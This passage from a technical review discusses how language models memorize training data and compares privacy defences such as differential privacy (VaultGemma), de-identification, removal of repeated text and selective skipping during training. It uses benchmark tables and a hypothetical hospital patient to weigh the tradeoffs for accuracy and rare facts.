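| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma kept about 80% of Gemma 3's advantage over guessing on SIQA, which offers three answers, but only 28% on TriviaQA, where guessing is almost useless. Private training may prevent a model from storing facts that few documents mention, which would explain part of the loss. It wouldn't explain all of it, because VaultGemma also kept only about 39% of the advantage on HellaSwag, which doesn't ask for particular facts. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with privacy, since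 Gemma 3 has a newer design and was trained on other data. Noise also makes training less stable, as Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model.

Sinha and colleagues tested for memorization by giving the model 50-token openings from about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model did so for some passages. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the test probably missed the sequences most prone to memorization.

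The guarantee does not rule out this objection, because it treats each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate example. Google's sampling could include one document up to seven times. For seven copies, the budget is 14 rather than 2, and $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million. A sample spread evenly over the corpus contains few heavily repeated passages, so it is a poor test of how the model handles them.

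### The effect on factual accuracy

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, made a fairer comparison by adding Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of text as VaultGemma but is twice its size. They had the models write encyclopedia articles from titles, then used software to split each article into single claims and check them against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 and 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although its training ended before those Wikipedia articles existed.

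Private fine-tuning did less harm. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an autoregressive model with 6 billion parameters, on some 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including new ones about AI products that its pre-training text could not have covered. When it wrote about these products, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with $\epsilon = 16$ and 31.6% with $\epsilon = 8$. The figure was 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so with the tighter budget the model apparently learned nothing useful about the products, though it did not noticeably lose knowledge from pre-training. The private models made incorrect claims about what they had failed to learn instead of leaving it out, probably because noise spreads a model's probability over more of the possible next words.

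On many science topics, the privately fine-tuned model predicted the text better than the ordinary one, as measured by perplexity, but wrote less accurate articles. A study that measures only word prediction, as Anil and colleagues' did, can therefore miss the loss of accuracy that matters most to users.

Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With $\epsilon = 30$ it needed 60 copies per pass, and with $\epsilon = 13$ or less it learned none of the facts, even after 900 exposures. The test used only five facts at each frequency, and a small dataset requires far more noise than a large one for the same privacy budget. VaultGemma learned some facts at $\epsilon = 2$, so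 these thresholds do not carry over to large corpora. Still, the method should prevent a model from learning a fact that appears in only one patient's record, whether that fact is a secret or a useful rare case.

### De-identified text and words the model never has to predict

Many hospitals remove names, dates and record numbers from notes before training. DarkBERT classified web pages equally well with or without such identifiers in its training text. But a patient may also be recognizable from a rare job or diagnosis, which name-finding software does not look for.

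In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) propose using software to list direct identifiers, such as names, and every word that occurs in only one patient's documents. During further masked-word training, the software never masks the listed words, so BERT sees them as context but never has to predict them. For example, if Corrigan is the only patient whose documents contain "beekeeper", the word is never masked in her note.

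The researchers tested this on 928 hospital discharge summaries containing realistic substitute identifiers. About 60% of the distinct words appeared in only one patient's documents, but they made up less than 3% of the text, so nearly all of the text remained available for prediction. The table gives results for RoBERTa Large. The first row shows the share of training patients that a membership test identified while wrongly flagging 1% of other patients. The other two rows show F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, on later classification tasks.

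| Result | Ordinary training | Direct identifiers removed | Listed words never predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients found | 31.1% | 26.6% | 2.3% |
| Conditions related to obesity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Smoking status | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Removing direct identifiers therefore did not reduce performance on these tasks, but it gave little protection. With the smaller BERT, the attack even worked better on the model trained without direct identifiers (15.3%) than on the ordinary one (10.9%). Removal also reduced RoBERTa's accuracy at predicting hidden words from 0.83 to 0.79 after 16 passes, since names and dates help to predict neighbouring words. A version with differential privacy ($\epsilon = 8$) reached only about 0.5, but Boutet and colleagues did not report its results on the classification tasks.

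The identical F1 scores are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers do not report results for a RoBERTa without the extra training on hospital notes. If that model also scored 0.86 and 0.60, the tasks could not show how much any of these methods harmed performance. The tasks also cover obesity and smoking, which are common subjects. If Corrigan is the only patient with brucellosis, the model is never trained to predict that word, and a test on common conditions would not detect the loss. The long-tail theory predicts the most harm in rare cases like this one.

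The membership test also favours the method, because it counts how many of a patient's unique words the model predicts, and the training discourages predicting those words. Mireshghallah and colleagues' ratio test might still detect that the notes were in the training data.

A more serious weakness is that the listed words remain visible to the model. If two patients have brucellosis, the disease is no longer on the list, and the model can learn to predict it from Corrigan's name. An attacker who knows the name could then ask for the diagnosis. Boutet and colleagues' tests would not detect this because they count the identifiers a model outputs. The researchers acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee. They also conclude that a public model fine-tuned this way would not count as anonymous under the European Data Protection Board's opinion, because its original pre-training text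 included personal data.

### Removing text before fine-tuning

Repetition is a major cause of verbatim memorization, so deleting repeated text, called deduplication, is an obvious way to reduce it. Lee and colleagues argued in 2022 that deduplication makes language models better as well as less prone to copying. Borkar and colleagues found a strong link between repetition and memorization in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Using only how often a sequence recurred and how well it compressed, a classifier could predict which sequences a Pythia model would memorize in fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.96. Almost all the sequences that the model did not memorize were unique.

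Exact deduplication misses templates, where most of the wording repeats but a name or number changes. Borkar and colleagues therefore tried to predict memorization directly. They fine-tuned a model once, recorded which sequences it memorized, and trained a classifier to recognize such sequences from the original model's behaviour. Useful signs included a low initial loss and a large drop in loss after one training step on the sequence. The classifier then ranked new text by how likely it was to be memorized, before any model had trained on it.

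They tested its value on Qwen-2.5, an autoregressive model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model for one pass on a million sequences of 128 tokens, then repeated the training without the 10% of sequences that the classifier ranked highest. A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. The table shows the results with and without those sequences. The last five columns give percent accuracy on general tests of language and reasoning.

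| Fine-tuning text | Memorized (%) | Perplexity on new text | LAMBADA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (code) | 3.72 → 1.87 | 6.13 → 6.14 | 58.2 → 58.5 | 63.1 → 63.2 | 67.6 → 67.6 | 74.5 → 75.4 | 73.6 → 72.4 |
| OpenWebMath | 0.86 → 0.01 | 10.89 → 10.92 | 62.5 → 62.6 | 65.3 → 64.5 | 66.6 → 66.4 | 75.8 → 75.3 | 73.4 → 73.7 |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.039 → 0 | 18.39 → 18.45 | 62.3 → 62.4 | 65.1 → 65.2 | 66.0 → 65.7 | 75.8 → 76.1 | 71.0 → 70.7 |
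| PG-19 (books) | 0.072 → 0 | 18.83 → 18.90 | 53.8 → 54.1 | 60.5 → 62.0 | 64.4 → 64.4 | 74.3 → 74.4 | 73.6 → 72.0 |
| WildChat | 4.87 → 2.90 | 6.17 → 6.27 | 58.5 → 58.6 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 66.7 → 66.6 | 76.2 → 75.5 | 72.4 → 72.7 |

Removing a random 10% of sequences lowered memorization by at most 7%, so the effect depended on which sequences were removed. For FineWeb, removing the top 1% eliminated memorization. Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, and most changes were about the size of their standard errors, which range from 0.5 to 1.4 points.

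These benchmarks mainly test what Qwen learned in pre-training, and one pass over new text would hardly change the scores. Perplexity on new text of the same kind is more relevant. It rose in all five cases, but by no more than 1.6%, and some of the rise may come from having less data. None of the tests covered the content of the removed sequences, so a rare fact could have been lost without affecting the scores.

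### Why removal is sometimes harmless

By contrast, Zheng and Jiang found that removing the most memorized labelled examples hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. The two results are compatible because the studies removed nearly opposite kinds of data. Many of the sequences that Qwen and similar models memorized were website cookie notices, copyright statements, automatically generated code and lists of consecutive numbers. Others were well-known passages from the Bible and the US Declaration of Independence.

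Among the OpenWebMath sequences that a Pythia model learned quickly, short fragments of a typical memorized sequence recurred 4,700 times elsewhere in the fine-tuning text, against 35 times for comparable sequences that it did not memorize. Deleting one cookie notice, for example, does little harm to the model's performance because the model can learn the wording from other notices, and because the wording is of little use anyway.

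Zheng and Jiang instead removed examples such as the "iPod" and "mp3 player" pair, for which the model may have had no other evidence. Repeated text tends to score low on their measure because a model trained without one copy would still have the others. The same difference helps explain why Merullo and colleagues' weight edit damaged factual recall.

Suppose that 3,000 of the hospital's notes end with the same confidentiality notice, and one note, Corrigan's, mentions brucellosis. A model is more likely to reproduce the notice word for word than Corrigan's note, and the hospital can delete most copies of the notice with almost no loss in performance. That would greatly improve the model's score on a test that counts reproduced passages, but it wouldn't protect Corrigan. Deleting her note would protect her, but it might remove the model's only example of the disease.

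### Skipping text the model has already learned

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* examined whether stopping training at the right time could prevent memorization. The researchers trained autoregressive models for many passes on strings from artificial languages whose exact rules they knew. They counted only contextual memorization, meaning recall that learning the language cannot explain.

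By the time the model predicted new strings best, it had already memorized some of its training strings, and nearly all of them in a language with little regularity. Strings crossed the memorization threshold at different times, so no single stopping point suited them all. Larger training sets reduced this kind of memorization, even though the models could recite more strings. With more data, the models learned the rules better and relied less on memorizing particular strings, as Feldman and colleagues' theory predicts.

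The proposed remedy temporarily skips some training strings. After each pass, the software calculates what share of the test strings the model now predicts worse than before. If the share is 5%, for example, it leaves out the 5% of training strings with the lowest loss. A string returns if the model begins to forget it. At the point of best learning, the models had memorized less and predicted new strings about as well or better, after processing fewer training strings. Deduplication worked less well, because two strings that appear equally often can differ in how easily a model memorizes them.

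This method keeps difficult examples and drops easy ones, so it avoids the main drawback of deleting rare cases. The main evidence comes from artificial languages, though the researchers report similar benefits on natural text. They found memorization unavoidable with the training methods they tried, but they did not prove this mathematically. Skipping easy text also does not protect a secret that the model is still learning.

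### Repeated data and masked training

A hospital usually has few notes and must train on them many times. Masked training suits this unusually well. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 masked diffusion models and 100 autoregressive ones on 25 to 100 million tokens of web text. With 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models predicted new text best after 50 passes and then got worse, while the diffusion models were still improving after 500 passes.

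The researchers estimated how much fresh text the repeated text was worth. For $U$ unique tokens and $E$ passes, the formula is

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R^{*}}\right),$$

where $R^{*}$ describes how slowly the value of repetition fades. It was about 15 for autoregressive models in earlier work and about 500 for the diffusion models. After 100 passes over 100 million tokens, an autoregressive model has therefore gained as much as it would from about 1.6 billion fresh tokens, and a diffusion model as much as from 9.1 billion.

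If the same $R^{*}$ applied to BERT, its 40 passes would have been worth about 38 passes over fresh text, compared with 15 for an autoregressive model. The comparison is rough because BERT hides a fixed share of the words.

Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the difference to random masking. An autoregressive model has the same prediction task in every pass, while a masked model has to predict different words from different context each time. Their experiments giving autoregressive models more varied versions of the text supported this explanation. The best diffusion model also outperformed the best autoregressive one on a range of downstream tasks. However, this advantage required a lot of computation, and the autoregressive models did better with less. Earlier studies that used each text only once found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much computation as autoregressive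 models.

Prabhudesai and colleagues measured how well the models predicted new text, not how much of the training text they could reproduce. A model can leak passages without overfitting, as GPT-2 did. If a hospital trained for 100 passes because its model kept improving, it therefore could not tell from the loss on new notes whether the model was also memorizing old ones.
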